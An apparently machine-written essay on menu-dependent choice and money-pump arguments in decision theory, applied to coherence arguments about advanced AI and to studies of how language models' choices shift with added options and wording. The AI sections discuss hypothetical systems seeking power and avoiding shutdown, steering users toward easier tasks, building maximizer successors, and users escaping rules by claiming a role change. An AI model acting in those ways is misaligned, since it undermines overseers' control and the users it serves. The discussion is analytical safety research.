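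This reply to Sen can be made without including the norm in the description of the outcome. The description can call m₂ "the second largest of three", a fact about the plate that a greedy guest could also accept. Calling it "the polite slice" would assume what the description is supposed to explain. An adequate description needs only the facts the guest needs to apply their rule, and Sen's examples look inconsistent because the label "m" leaves one of those facts out. When outcomes are described more fully, fewer agents violate the consistency conditions, but the conditions are also harder to refute with examples like Sen's.

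### A defence that covers too much

Sen objected that if the menu becomes part of every option, conditions that compare choices across menus no longer rule anything out. For example, three slices described this way give nine options of the form "m from the plate {s, m, l}", and each appears on only one plate.

The defence of the guest adds only one fact about the plate, so it does not go that far. The observer's description of the slices determines how many of the 24 possible patterns of choice a single ranking can explain.

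| What the description includes | Number of options | Patterns a single ranking can explain |
|---|---|---|
| The slice | 3 | 6 |
| The slice and whether it is the largest on the plate | 4 | 10 |
| The slice and the whole menu | 9 | 24 |

Under the middle row, the guest passes, but not everyone does. For example, someone who takes m from the full plate but l from {m, l} still fails, because m is the second largest on both plates.

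But nothing in the theory so far requires the observer to stop at the middle row. Gustafsson raises this problem in *Money-Pump Arguments* on behalf of the standard theory. The professor with cyclic preferences might say that paying a fee for contract A when it could have been free is a different and worse outcome than paying a fee for it in ordinary circumstances. The professor could then prefer contract B to that worse outcome, refuse the dean's first offer and pay nothing. If anyone may divide outcomes this finely, every sequence of choices is rational under some description, and the requirement to avoid cycles rules out nothing.

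Sen and Gustafsson therefore agree that unlimited redescription leaves the theory without content. Unlike Sen, Gustafsson wants to keep the consistency requirements, and so needs a rule for when to count two outcomes as the same.

### When two outcomes count as one

Under Gustafsson's Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, two final outcomes are the same exactly when rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. A final outcome here is a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about.

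The philosopher John Broome had proposed a similar rule, which distinguishes two outcomes exactly when it is rational to prefer one of them. The rules differ if rationality can require a person to leave two outcomes unranked. Suppose a life as a judge and a life as a monk are so different that nobody could rationally prefer either or be indifferent between them. Broome's rule would then treat the two lives as a single outcome, while Gustafsson's would distinguish them.

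Indifference might seem too loose a basis for identity. Suppose a coffee drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. If rationality requires indifference between cups that taste alike, then one lump is the same as two, and two the same as three, yet one is not the same as three. Gustafsson answers that the drinker can tell one lump from two indirectly, by noticing that the one-lump cup tastes different from a three-lump cup while the two-lump cup does not. So a relation to a third thing can distinguish two outcomes. This is only limited help to the guest, since the third cup does not have to be on offer.

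One of Broome's examples is closer to the guest's situation. As Mamou tells it, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he does not want to look like a coward. Maurice can defend himself by distinguishing "home when the alternative is Rome" from "home when the alternative is mountaineering". He then ranks the first above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the second, so his preferences no longer form a cycle.

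*Money-Pump Arguments* considers someone with these preferences who also prefers mountaineering to "home when the alternative is Rome". This brings back the cycle, but nobody can exploit it directly, because offering the mountaineering trip would change what the alternative to home is. Gustafsson's solution is that the person may reasonably care about being a coward, but not merely about which other trip was on offer. "Home when the alternative is Rome" is then the same outcome as "home without being a coward", and a trader could offer that against mountaineering, which makes a money pump possible. For instance, someone who had climbed a dangerous peak the week before might stay at home without anyone doubting their courage.

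The same reasoning lets the guest defend their choices by appealing to greed, and lets the host test that defence. If the guest cares about avoiding greed, m₂ is the same outcome as "m without being greedy", which a host could offer without putting l on the plate. Suppose everyone else has eaten their fill and the host asks the guest to take either of the last two slices. A guest who cares only about avoiding greed should now take m. If they still insist on s, they rank s above m without greed, but their choice from the full plate ranks m without greed above s. Appealing to greed would no longer make their choices consistent.

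Gustafsson's treatment of another example suggests that a guest who does take m in that situation is not required to be indifferent between m₂ and m₁. A mother has one treat, which she cannot divide, and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. If the treat going to either child is worth 10 to her, the coin toss is also worth 10 under expected utility theory, so she has no reason to prefer it. And if she ignored the first toss after Abigail had won it, she would want another, and might pay for toss after toss.

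The economist Mark Machina used this example to argue that a rational agent can consider parts of a decision that are already over. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness. If her preference is rational, "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets the treat unfairly" are different final outcomes. Suppose that giving either child the treat is worth 10, and that fairness adds 2. The toss is then worth 12, and so is giving Abigail the treat once she has won it. Giving it to Benjamin instead is worth 10.

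The two outcomes for Abigail differ only in how she got the treat. If that can be enough to make them different outcomes, it is hard to see why the difference between leaving the best slice for someone else and taking it oneself could never be enough.

### Sticking to a plan

A guest could also avoid the fee in Case 3 by planning to wait and take m from the second plate, and then doing so. This is resolute choice, which means following one's plan even where one would choose differently without it. *Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six forms of resolute choice and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. Five of them would apply to the guest as follows.

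| Approach | What the guest does at the second plate | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | Takes m while preferring s | It is irrational to choose against a preference that already includes everything one cares about |
| Revision | Takes m, because adopting the plan changed their preferences | If the guest has to change their preferences to escape, the original ones still look irrational |
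| Constraint | Takes m, because the plan has made them unable to take s | People who adopt a plan can still depart from it |
| Second-Order | Takes m out of a higher-order preference for being steadfast | This preference belongs among the guest's ordinary preferences |
| Conservative | Takes s, because this approach follows a plan only if one does not prefer to abandon it | It does not stop the Upfront Money Pump |

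Revision and Constraint have another weakness. Both give the guest an extra option at the first plate, either to change their preferences or to restrict their later choices, but Case 3 as described has no such option. If the trader did allow it, they could charge enough to make it unattractive, and the guest would face the original problem again.

The remaining form, the Fine-Grained Approach, is the one that resembles redescription. The agent cares whether they stick to the plan, so the description of each outcome includes whether they did. At the dean's last offer, for example, the professor chooses between "A and sticking to the plan" and "C and abandoning it", rather than between A and C. A professor who prefers the first keeps A without paying.

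Gustafsson objects that a rational person would not care about this for its own sake. Having decided on a plan is no reason to follow it after the reasons for it have gone. The professor preferred C to A even when making the plan, and still does at the last offer.

A professor might instead care about not being money-pumped. In the dean's original scheme, the professor eventually holds B and can pay to return to A. A professor with this concern would keep B, because paying would complete the pump. Gustafsson considers this irrational too, because the chance to have A for free is gone whatever the professor does now. That loss is a sunk cost, like the price of a non-refundable theatre ticket. It was a mistake to give up A and then have to buy it back, but paying for A need not be a mistake once it is no longer free.

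In the Upfront Money Pump, the professor has not yet lost anything when the dean makes the first offer, but Gustafsson argues that they should still treat the loss of A as a cost that will be sunk, and pay the fee. Gustafsson's reason is that once the professor has refused to pay at the first offer, the later offers involve no fee, so a dislike of being pumped cannot affect those choices. The professor therefore knows from the start that they will not keep A for free.

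### Whether the objection reaches manners

Two guests can appeal to the facts about l, but Gustafsson's objection to the Fine-Grained Approach does not affect them equally. The first pays 10 cents at the first plate because m₂ is better than m₁. This respects decision-tree separability, since l is on the plate when the guest chooses. The second waits, takes m from the second plate and says that this is not greedy because l was there earlier. Only the second guest has to explain why an option that is no longer available should still matter.

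The explanation depends on what happened to l. If another guest ate it, whoever takes m still has less cake than that person. The guest who waits takes into account that someone else has had the best slice, just as the mother, remembering who won the toss, takes into account that Benjamin has had his chance. Neither is grieving over a lost opportunity, and caring about this seems entirely reasonable. But m is then a polite choice from either plate, so the guest who paid 10 cents for it got nothing for the money.

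The trader might instead give the next person in line the largest slice left on the plate from which the guest chooses. If the guest takes m at the first plate, that person gets l, and if the guest takes m at the second, that person gets s. By paying 10 cents, the guest gets someone else a slice worth $6 instead of one worth $1. Rationality can hardly require indifference between these outcomes, so the guest who pays loses nothing by their own standards, and the guest who waits and takes m has no good excuse for doing so.

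Both defences are weakest if the trader throws away whatever is left and nobody is watching. The two ways of getting m then affect only the guest, and someone with manners purely for the sake of others would have no reason to prefer either. The guest might say that reaching for the biggest slice is a bad habit, whether or not anyone else is there. Gustafsson lets the traveller care about being a coward, which is also a matter of character, so it would be odd to rule this out. But it is doubtful that taking m is greedy if it would otherwise be thrown away.

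The sunk-cost argument defeats a wish not to have been pumped, because that wish concerns only the agent's own lost opportunity. The argument doesn't apply to all norms. Some concern how other people have fared or what kind of person one is, and such facts can persist after the options that gave rise to them are gone.

### Which concerns are reasonable

All of these verdicts rest on judgements about what a person may sensibly care about, which includes cowardice, fairness and leaving cake for others but not having once made a plan. Money pumps seemed attractive because they offered a way to show that an agent was irrational using only its own preferences, whatever those were. *Money-Pump Arguments* accepts that restricting what people can rationally prefer departs from a purely formal decision theory. This is a serious concession to Sen, who had always said that nobody could apply the conditions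 without an outside view of the agent's aims. Without such restrictions, though, the professor would be blameless too.

Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) is about this choice. A Humean, in this sense, believes that no preference can be irrational, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratch on one's little finger. A moderate Humean, unlike an extreme one, adds that some preferences cannot rationally go together. It is irrational to prefer one action if you prefer the result of the other and don't care which action you take for its own sake. Preferences must also be consistent, which rules out cycles. Moderate Humeans usually take the axioms of decision theory to express such consistency constraints.

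Broome argues that this middle position is unstable. Maurice can always escape the ban on cycles by dividing his outcomes more finely. To prevent this, rationality must require indifference between some pairs of outcomes. But such a requirement would rule out a particular preference regardless of what else the person prefers, and no Humean can accept that. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean has to become an extreme one or give up being a Humean.

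The limit on redescription can take two forms in Broome's work. A principle of individuation merges two outcomes unless they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. A requirement of indifference keeps the outcomes separate but does not allow a person to rank one above the other without such a difference. Under either form, the guest's preferences are inconsistent if nothing about m₂ and m₁ justifies a preference between them. If the two outcomes merge, the guest ranks m above s and also s above m. If they remain separate, the guest ranks m₂ above s and s above m₁, which violates transitivity because rationality requires ranking m₁ level with m₂. The guest's consistency therefore depends on whether the difference between m₁ and m₂ justifies a preference, and Broome's principles do not settle that by themselves.

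Mamou thinks the moderate Humean can resist Broome's argument. Standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem includes everything relevant to the agent, so it can't be used to judge whether a description is legitimate. Mamou would leave that to a separate theory of how agents represent their choices. The philosopher Philip Pettit had reached the related conclusion that decision theory depends on everyday psychology to determine which outcomes are the same, because people are moved by the properties of outcomes. On views like these, whether m₂ and m₁ are different depends at least partly on the guest, and an observer may be able to tell without deciding what guests ought to care about.

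The philosopher James Dreier proposed a test of whether Maurice's preferences are rational. Maurice should imagine a choice he could never actually face, between mountaineering and "home when the alternative is Rome". If he would choose home, his concern about the alternatives is genuine and his preferences are rational. They are not rational if he had merely failed to notice that they formed a cycle. Mamou objects that the test can target the wrong concern. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but she makes them because being in Rome makes her homesick whenever she could have stayed at home. She has no special attitude to refusing mountaineering, so she may fail Dreier's test even though her choices make sense. To avoid this, the questioner would have to ask about every concern that might depend on the alternatives, which places a heavy burden on the person answering.

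How much this matters depends on whether we are judging an agent's rationality or asking whether someone can exploit it. A professor who sincerely hated paying for what could have been free would refuse the dean's first offer and accept B at the second. Gustafsson could still call this preference irrational, but the dean would make no money from it. Exploitability concerns losses by the agent's own standards, so knowing what the agent really cares about is enough to assess it.

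In Case 3, a friend could test this by offering at no charge, before the first plate, to hold the guest to a decision to take m from the second plate. A guest who truly ranks m₁ below m₂ would decline and pay the 10 cents, because being held to the decision would not make taking the largest slice any more polite. A guest who would gladly accept does not think any difference between the two slices is worth 10 cents. Without the friend, both guests pay the trader the same fee, but only the second has been exploited.

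## What menu dependence does to coherence arguments about advanced AI

Some AI safety researchers use money pumps to predict how advanced AI systems will behave, not to judge whether anyone is rational. Their reasoning, which they call the coherence argument, has three steps:

1. Sufficiently capable AI systems will avoid sure losses.
2. Only agents that act as if they maximize expected utility avoid sure losses.
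3. So sufficiently capable AI systems will act as if they maximize expected utility.

An agent maximizes expected utility if it gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighting outcomes by how likely it thinks they are. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that earlier work has shown that maximizers with a wide range of utility functions would seek power and avoid shutdown. If every capable system has to be a maximizer, as coherence arguments conclude, developers can only try to give it a harmless utility function.

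### From pizza to expected utility

Yudkowsky set out the reasoning behind the second step in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). The first example is someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Like the professor, this person pays to swap slices around this cycle and ends up with the original slice. Yudkowsky calls this a "dominated strategy" because refusing every swap would have been strictly better.

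In the next example, Alice wastes fruit by trading at inconsistent rates. She starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. This leaves her with five apples and one orange, three fewer apples than she started with. She bought oranges at four apples each and sold them for two and three. An agent that never wastes fruit like this must trade as if each kind of fruit had a consistent relative value, and utility is a unit for expressing such values.

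In another example, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utilities fit both preferences, because the second pair is the first with every chance of winning halved. Suppose a coin toss decides whether such a person plays, and a switch decides whether they play for the certain $1 million or the $5 million gamble. The switch starts on the $1 million. Before the toss, they pay a penny to move it to the gamble. If the toss lets them play, they pay another penny to move it back. Whichever way the coin lands, they end up with less money than if they had left the switch alone.

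Yudkowsky describes these examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not as proofs, and grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he argues that if people cannot see a powerful system going in circles, it will look to them at least approximately like a maximizer.

### Where the pumps run out

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) divides the second step into four parts. By a standard theorem, an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility when its preferences meet four conditions, so the argument needs a money pump against agents that violate each one.

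| Condition | What it requires | Who violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Someone who cannot rank an apple against an orange, even with a cent added to one |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | The professor |
| Independence | If A is better than B, a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, with the same alternative in both cases | The person with the switch |
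| Continuity | If A is better than B, and B than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse | Someone who would never give up B to risk C for the sake of A, however small the risk |

According to Bales, nobody has found such a pump for continuity. The person in the last row might pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and also pay a penny to remove a 0.01% risk. The penny buys a lower risk, so the loss is not certain, though the choice may look foolish. Bales suggests that researchers could drop continuity or adopt it as a simplifying assumption.

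The condition of independence is still in dispute. *On The Independence Axiom*, an essay from March 2026, argues that agents can give it up without becoming irrational or exploitable. It cites research on updateless agents, which keep to the plan they would have chosen before learning how things turned out. Such an agent would move the switch once and leave it there. *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson 2026), from the same month, argues that agents who care whether they know the odds can be money-pumped under very general conditions. These agents also depart from expected utility theory, and might, for example, prefer betting on a fair coin to betting on one of unknown bias.

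Even expected utility maximizers may be willing to choose dominated options. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* examines Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, and finds that dominated options usually tie with some of the options that dominate them. For example, if the possible states of the world are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, Savage's conditions give each single state a probability of zero. A maximizer is then indifferent to losing a dollar in state 7 alone, so it may choose a dominated option, though not a sure loss.

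### Preferences with gaps

Thornley challenges the completeness part of the second step. Writers on AI safety often say that theorems prove this step, but Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) examines the theorems they cite and finds that none does. The theorem behind the four conditions does not mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky had called the real argument, does, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments might fill the gap, but they depend on assumptions about how agents choose, which Thornley thinks capable systems could violate.

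Thornley's alternative is a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Someone who cannot rank an apple against an orange may swap the apple for the orange. Under the policy, they then refuse to pay a cent to swap back, because having the apple and one cent less is worse than keeping the apple, which they have already turned down.

This policy never makes agents act against their preferences, as long as their strict preferences are transitive and they foresee the offers. Suppose an agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. With foresight, it would have avoided this choice if both were worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the policy requires Z. That goes against the agent's preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would have avoided the choice.

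Petersen, whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite alongside Thornley, turned the idea into a formal rule. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent rules out any that was worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proved that this rule protects agents with incomplete preferences, even when chance affects the outcome. Critics objected that once the agent has settled on a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but this does not show that it preferred one to the other.

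Thornley's agent protects itself in much the same way as the guest who counts slices already passed by. Both let an option that is no longer available affect a later choice, which violates decision-tree separability. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats separability as a requirement of rationality, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the success of such policies casts doubt on it. But Thornley's agent uses memory only to choose between options it cannot rank, while the guest can rank the slices and uses memory to decide which ones the norm permits.

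### A utility function for any behaviour

Rohin Shah raised a different objection: the conclusion of the coherence argument rules out almost nothing, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function over whole histories of the world. For example, a creature that lies on the ground twitching maximizes the function that assigns 1 to histories with exactly those twitches and 0 to all others. Bales adds that even someone who pays to trade food in a circle may have wanted a banana at one moment, a carrot at the next and an apple after that.

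*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and the pursuit of goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, tries to identify that connection. Coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. And a system does not necessarily have a utility function just because an observer can invent one for it.

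In one of Grace's examples, an assistant agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 for less than it could have had for $5. If it wants a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it makes such choices, though we could also imagine that it wanted exactly this series of deals. Grace expects such changes to make a system pursue roughly its old aims less wastefully, and very rarely to produce anything like the twitching creature.

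Grace describes three sources of pressure: the system may reform itself, its makers may reform it, or more coherent systems may outcompete it. Grace does not claim to know how strong these pressures are, and notes that they have not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

Some systems that treat similar things differently have no reason of their own to stop. Grace imagines one that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. A trader could give it a red ball for fifteen blue balls every Tuesday and take the ball back for ten every Wednesday. If the system wants red balls on Tuesdays, it may be content to give up five blue balls a week to have one. Its owner, who does not care what day it is, might well object to the loss.

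### One ranking for every menu

The guest is more like the system that cares about Tuesdays than like the professor or the agent with gaps in its preferences. Each of the four conditions concerns comparisons between two options. Bales, for example, defines a preference for A over B as a disposition to choose A when offered the two. By that test, the guest's preferences are complete and transitive. The guest's choices from every pair fit a utility of 3 for the small slice, 2 for the medium and 1 for the large, but the choice from the full plate does not.

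The coherence argument therefore needs two assumptions that its usual statement leaves out: that an agent uses the same ranking on every menu, and that an option is the same outcome whichever menu it comes from. A norm-follower can reject either assumption without having cyclic or incomplete preferences.

In Case 3, a guest with foresight pays 10 cents for a medium slice that would have been free at the next plate. Whether this supports the first assumption depends on how the guest understands the norm.

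| The guest's view of the norm | Sure loss in Case 3? | Maximizes a fixed utility function? |
|---|---|---|
| It applies to each plate separately, but the medium slice is the same outcome from either | Yes, 10 cents | Not over slices |
| It applies to each plate separately, and taking the medium slice as the largest is a different, worse outcome | No, the fee buys the better outcome | Yes, over slices described together with their rank |
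| It covers every slice offered during the dinner | No, the guest waits and pays nothing | Yes during one dinner, but not over slices at different dinners |

The guest in the last row illustrates Cubitt and Sugden's point that agents can be safe from money pumps without satisfying the standard consistency conditions.

The guest in the middle row is a maximizer, as the coherence argument predicts, but only because the description of each outcome now includes the slice's rank on the plate. This adds much less detail than Shah's histories do, but we still could not predict whether the guest would take the largest slice if we knew only that they maximized some utility function. Bales concludes more generally that the theory is informative only once we know something about the agent's utility function. For a norm-follower, this includes knowing the norm.

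### Opponents who control the menus

To exploit the guest in the first row, a trader must know the norm, control both plates and take the trouble to set them up. Bales argues that immunity to exploitation has no benefit if the exploitation never happens, and that immunity to money pumps does not protect against fraud, threats or better-informed opponents. If such a trader appeared at one dinner in a thousand, the guest would lose an average of a hundredth of a cent per dinner. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite Laibson and Yariv, who found that competitive markets protect people whose preferences do not fit expected utility theory.

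These reassurances are weaker for software. A company may run a million copies of a system that all follow the same norm, so a trader who discovered the norm could collect 10 cents from each copy, or $100,000 in total. Bales also mentions that an adversary might get hold of a system's source code, which would make its weaknesses easier to find.

Sellers can also profit from a system's norm without causing it a sure loss by its own standards. Suppose an assistant books the best hotel room it can, but never the most expensive one. If a hotel has rooms at $200 and $300, the assistant books the $200 room. If the hotel adds a $900 suite, the assistant books the $300 room. The assistant has followed its rule both times and has no reason to object. But its employer has paid $100 more because of a suite nobody wanted, and so has a reason to change the rule. This is Grace's second source of pressure,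 and it doesn't require the assistant to be incoherent.

### Training on profit

Training can remove a norm even if nobody tries to exploit it. Suppose developers reward a system with the value of the slice it ends up with, minus any fees, using the earlier values of $1, $3 and $6. From the full plate, a system that takes the large slice earns 6, and one that follows the guest's norm earns 3. This difference is thirty times the fee in Case 3, so training would favor taking the large slice. It would also work against a consistent preference for small slices, which shows that the norm would disappear because it earns less reward, not because it is incoherent. If the developers also deducted 6 for taking the largest slice, that choice would earn nothing and training would favor the norm.

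Bales doubts that even strong pressure to be competent removes every exploitable pattern. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. If one director ranks X above Y above Z, another ranks Y above Z above X, and a third ranks Z above X above Y, majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards presumably keep voting because it has other benefits or because nobody exploits the cycles. Removing such patterns also takes effort that an AI developer might better spend teaching a system to understand financial markets.

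Bales concludes that training will probably push systems to resist exploitation in the situations they are most likely to meet, but not in all possible situations. If so, training is most likely to weaken the norms that ordinary customers and sellers can easily exploit.

### Self-modification

A system that could redesign itself would judge any change by its present standards. Bales considers a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It is thinking of building a successor without this cycle. If the successor prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to get A instead of C. The original prefers C to A, so it would see this as paying for something worse.

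The same reasoning gives a norm-follower little incentive to drop its norm. Suppose a system shares the standards of the guest for whom breaking the norm is as bad as losing $6. In Case 3, a successor without the norm would take the large slice for free. By the original system's standards, that outcome is worth $0, while the medium slice with its fee is worth $2.90. Dropping the norm would avoid the 10-cent fee but leave the system $2.90 worse off overall by those standards.

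It would be better for the system to start counting slices it has already passed up. If it agrees that this makes taking the free medium slice polite, it gains 10 cents and still follows the norm. So when a system judges the change for itself, money pumps mainly give it reason to change how it applies the norm over time. It would have reason to abandon the norm only if it cared little about it or could not find a sensible way to apply it across several offers.

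*Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023) makes a broader case against expecting systems to turn themselves into maximizers. It argues that the values of humans, animals and trained AI systems act as "contextual influences on decision making", not as a single fixed goal. One commenter suggested that such agents would resolve conflicts among the things they care about most, but would not become maximizers in every context, since that would go against their existing preferences. Another replied that they could leave themselves unchanged and still build maximizers. This objection is serious because a system's respect for a norm offers little protection if the system does not apply the norm to what it builds.

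### Norms that belong to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers should want some systems to depart from expected utility theory. People have different goals and obligations as parents and as workers, and are often willing to trade one value off against another within a role but not across their whole lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that developers align each system with standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on.

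They argue that current methods already do something like this. When people rate a chatbot's answers during training, they usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, not which answer would be best for them personally. The standard for a general assistant would be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits that it may not know what someone wants, and does not pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice between careers. It respects the values behind a person's requests, and may refuse to help them harm others.

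Giving a system a different reward function for each context does not prevent it from seeking out contexts with higher rewards. If R(s, c) is the reward in state s and context c, a system that operates across contexts may try to maximize the sum of these rewards over time. This would give it a reason, for example, to persuade users to ask for easier tasks.

The guest who counts the medium slice as a different outcome on different plates has a similar incentive. They get a slice worth $1 from the plate with two slices and one worth $3 from the full plate, so they would pay up to $2 for the host to bring out a large slice they don't intend to eat. Describing outcomes more fully means this guest no longer counts as exploited, but it also gives them a reason to control the menu. In an AI system, that incentive could be a more serious problem than losing 10 cents.

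Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest borrowing Thornley's idea of incomplete preferences. The system would rank all the ways things could go under any given sequence of contexts, but would not rank different sequences against each other. It would try to do well in whatever context it was in, without any reliable tendency to change the context. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into systems at scale.

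### Whether norm-followers are harder to predict

A system without one ranking for all menus is harder to predict, and so harder to oversee, if we do not know its norm. A developer who tested the system on only two options at a time could be as wrong about larger menus as someone who had only seen the guest choose from pairs. The tests would have to include menus as large and varied as those the system will face in use.

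If we know the norm and the ranking behind it, a norm-follower is no harder to predict than a maximizer whose utility function we know. A published rule such as "never book the most expensive room" may be easier to check than a utility function learned in training.

Norms attached to roles add another difficulty, because a system must decide which role it is in and when that role ends. A user who wants an assistant to ignore a rule can claim that the assistant is now in a different role, just as the trader might claim that a new plate starts a new dinner. Predicting such a system requires knowing both what it does in each role and who can change its role.

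## How language models' choices change with options and wording

An assistant that books hotel rooms might switch from a $200 room to a $300 one because the hotel added a $900 suite, because the website started quoting prices per week, or because the user mentioned that the trip is a honeymoon. Adding the suite changes the menu, quoting weekly prices changes only the wording, and the honeymoon changes the situation. Researchers have found large effects of all three kinds in language models. A norm like the guest's could explain a response to the suite, and a good assistant should probably respond to the honeymoon, but it is harder to think of a norm that would justify responding to weekly prices.

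### Adding an option

Most experiments on menus test independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), a form of menu independence for choosers that behave partly at random. Under IIA, adding a third option does not change the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other. If a model picks x twice as often as y from {x, y}, it must still pick x twice as often as y when z is added, however often it picks z. The guest violates IIA in the most extreme way possible, because adding the large slice switches them from always taking the small one to always taking the medium one.

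Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They had it sort customer requests and news stories by topic. They fixed their hypotheses, test items and analysis code before taking any measurements, then made 299,463 calls to the model.

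For each text, the study measured the odds of the right label against the most tempting wrong one, then added a third label and measured them again, keeping the text and the two original labels the same. It balanced the order of the labels and subtracted the variation that appears when Jev answers the same question twice. The table covers the 573 customer requests on which both original labels had a real chance of being chosen.

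| Added label | Typical change in the odds | Average direction, with the new label listed last |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated field | 1.22 to 1.26 times | Slightly toward the right label |
| Similar to the right label | 1.30 to 1.36 times | None detectable |
| Similar to the wrong label | 1.27 to 1.38 times | 1.10 times toward the right label |
| A paraphrase of the wrong label | 1.54 to 1.68 times | 1.44 times toward the right label |

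A label from an unrelated field, such as a news topic in a list of banking problems, received at most 0.1% of the probability but still typically changed the odds enough to turn an even chance into 55%. Longer lists had larger effects. When unrelated labels were used as padding, the odds typically changed by a factor of 1.3 with 4 options, 2 with 32 and 2.8 with 255. Adding up to 128 unrelated questions to the same call made almost no difference, so Jev is sensitive to the other options but not to all added text.

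The paraphrase had the largest effect, but IIA is a poor standard in that case. Suppose a model gives "lost card" 60% and "stolen card" 40%, and someone adds "card theft". If the new label is as likely as "stolen card", IIA requires 43% for "lost card" and 29% for each of the others. But "lost card" should stay at 60%, and the other two should split the remaining 40%, because they mean the same thing. Jev's result was in between. The right label's average probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, but the paraphrase received about a third of the two wrong labels' combined probability, rather than the half it would get from an even split.

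In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a separate worst-case test of Jev. They tried ten irrelevant options on each question and counted how often at least one moved Jev's answer from one original option to another. This happened on 10.9% of questions, but repeating the identical question changed the answer on 5.1%, so random variation could account for about half of the effect. For Mercury Decide, another commercial model, the figures were 16.0% and 1.5%.

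Menu effects can be quite regular. *Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and R, 2026) studied Laya, a small open model of the same type as Jev, using lists of 2 to 35 options in which each longer list contained the shorter ones. If all wrong options were equally tempting, IIA would imply that doubling their number halves the odds of a right answer. In Laya, doubling the number of wrong options divided the odds by only 1.6 to 1.8. A formula fitted to lists of up to six options predicted accuracy on lists of 7 to 12 options to within 0.6 percentage points on average, but it was off by 5 to 11 points on long lists that mixed labels from five subjects.

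Sorting texts has right answers, and they should not depend on the list. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a choice that is a matter of taste. The models chose between two investment portfolios described only by expected return and risk, and answered with a single letter without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster then added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both others.

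Adding this portfolio changed the odds between the original two in every model. On an index where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model. In a single comparison, the lower score would mean the odds changed about fifteenfold, and the higher score would mean they changed by 17%. When choosing from pairs, the models always gave the higher probability to a portfolio that was better in both respects, and 86% to 100% of the tested chains of comparisons were transitive. They therefore look consistent to an observer who only offers two options at a time, as the guest does. When the menu grew, however, the models mostly kept the same ranking, unlike the guest, and only the strength of their preferences changed. The effect would therefore alter their choice only between options they valued almost equally.

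Removing an option can also change how a model chooses among the rest. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question about how important family is. With all the answers available, a model might give "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. Without "not at all important", which had almost no probability, the figures might be 75% and 15%. The odds of "very important" over "not very important" would then fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

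### Rewording and reordering

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models from 11 families to choose A or B in a hypothetical vote. Everyone who chooses A survives, but those who choose B die if fewer than half of the voters choose B. One version of the prompt describes what each choice means for the person making it, while the other describes the outcomes for the group, where those who chose B die if most people choose A and everyone survives if most choose B. Each model answered each version 20 times, with no memory of earlier answers and no other instructions.

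The models chose B in 4.3% of answers to the first version and 68.8% of answers to the second. The size of the shift varied by model family. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went from choosing it 25% of the time to 35%.

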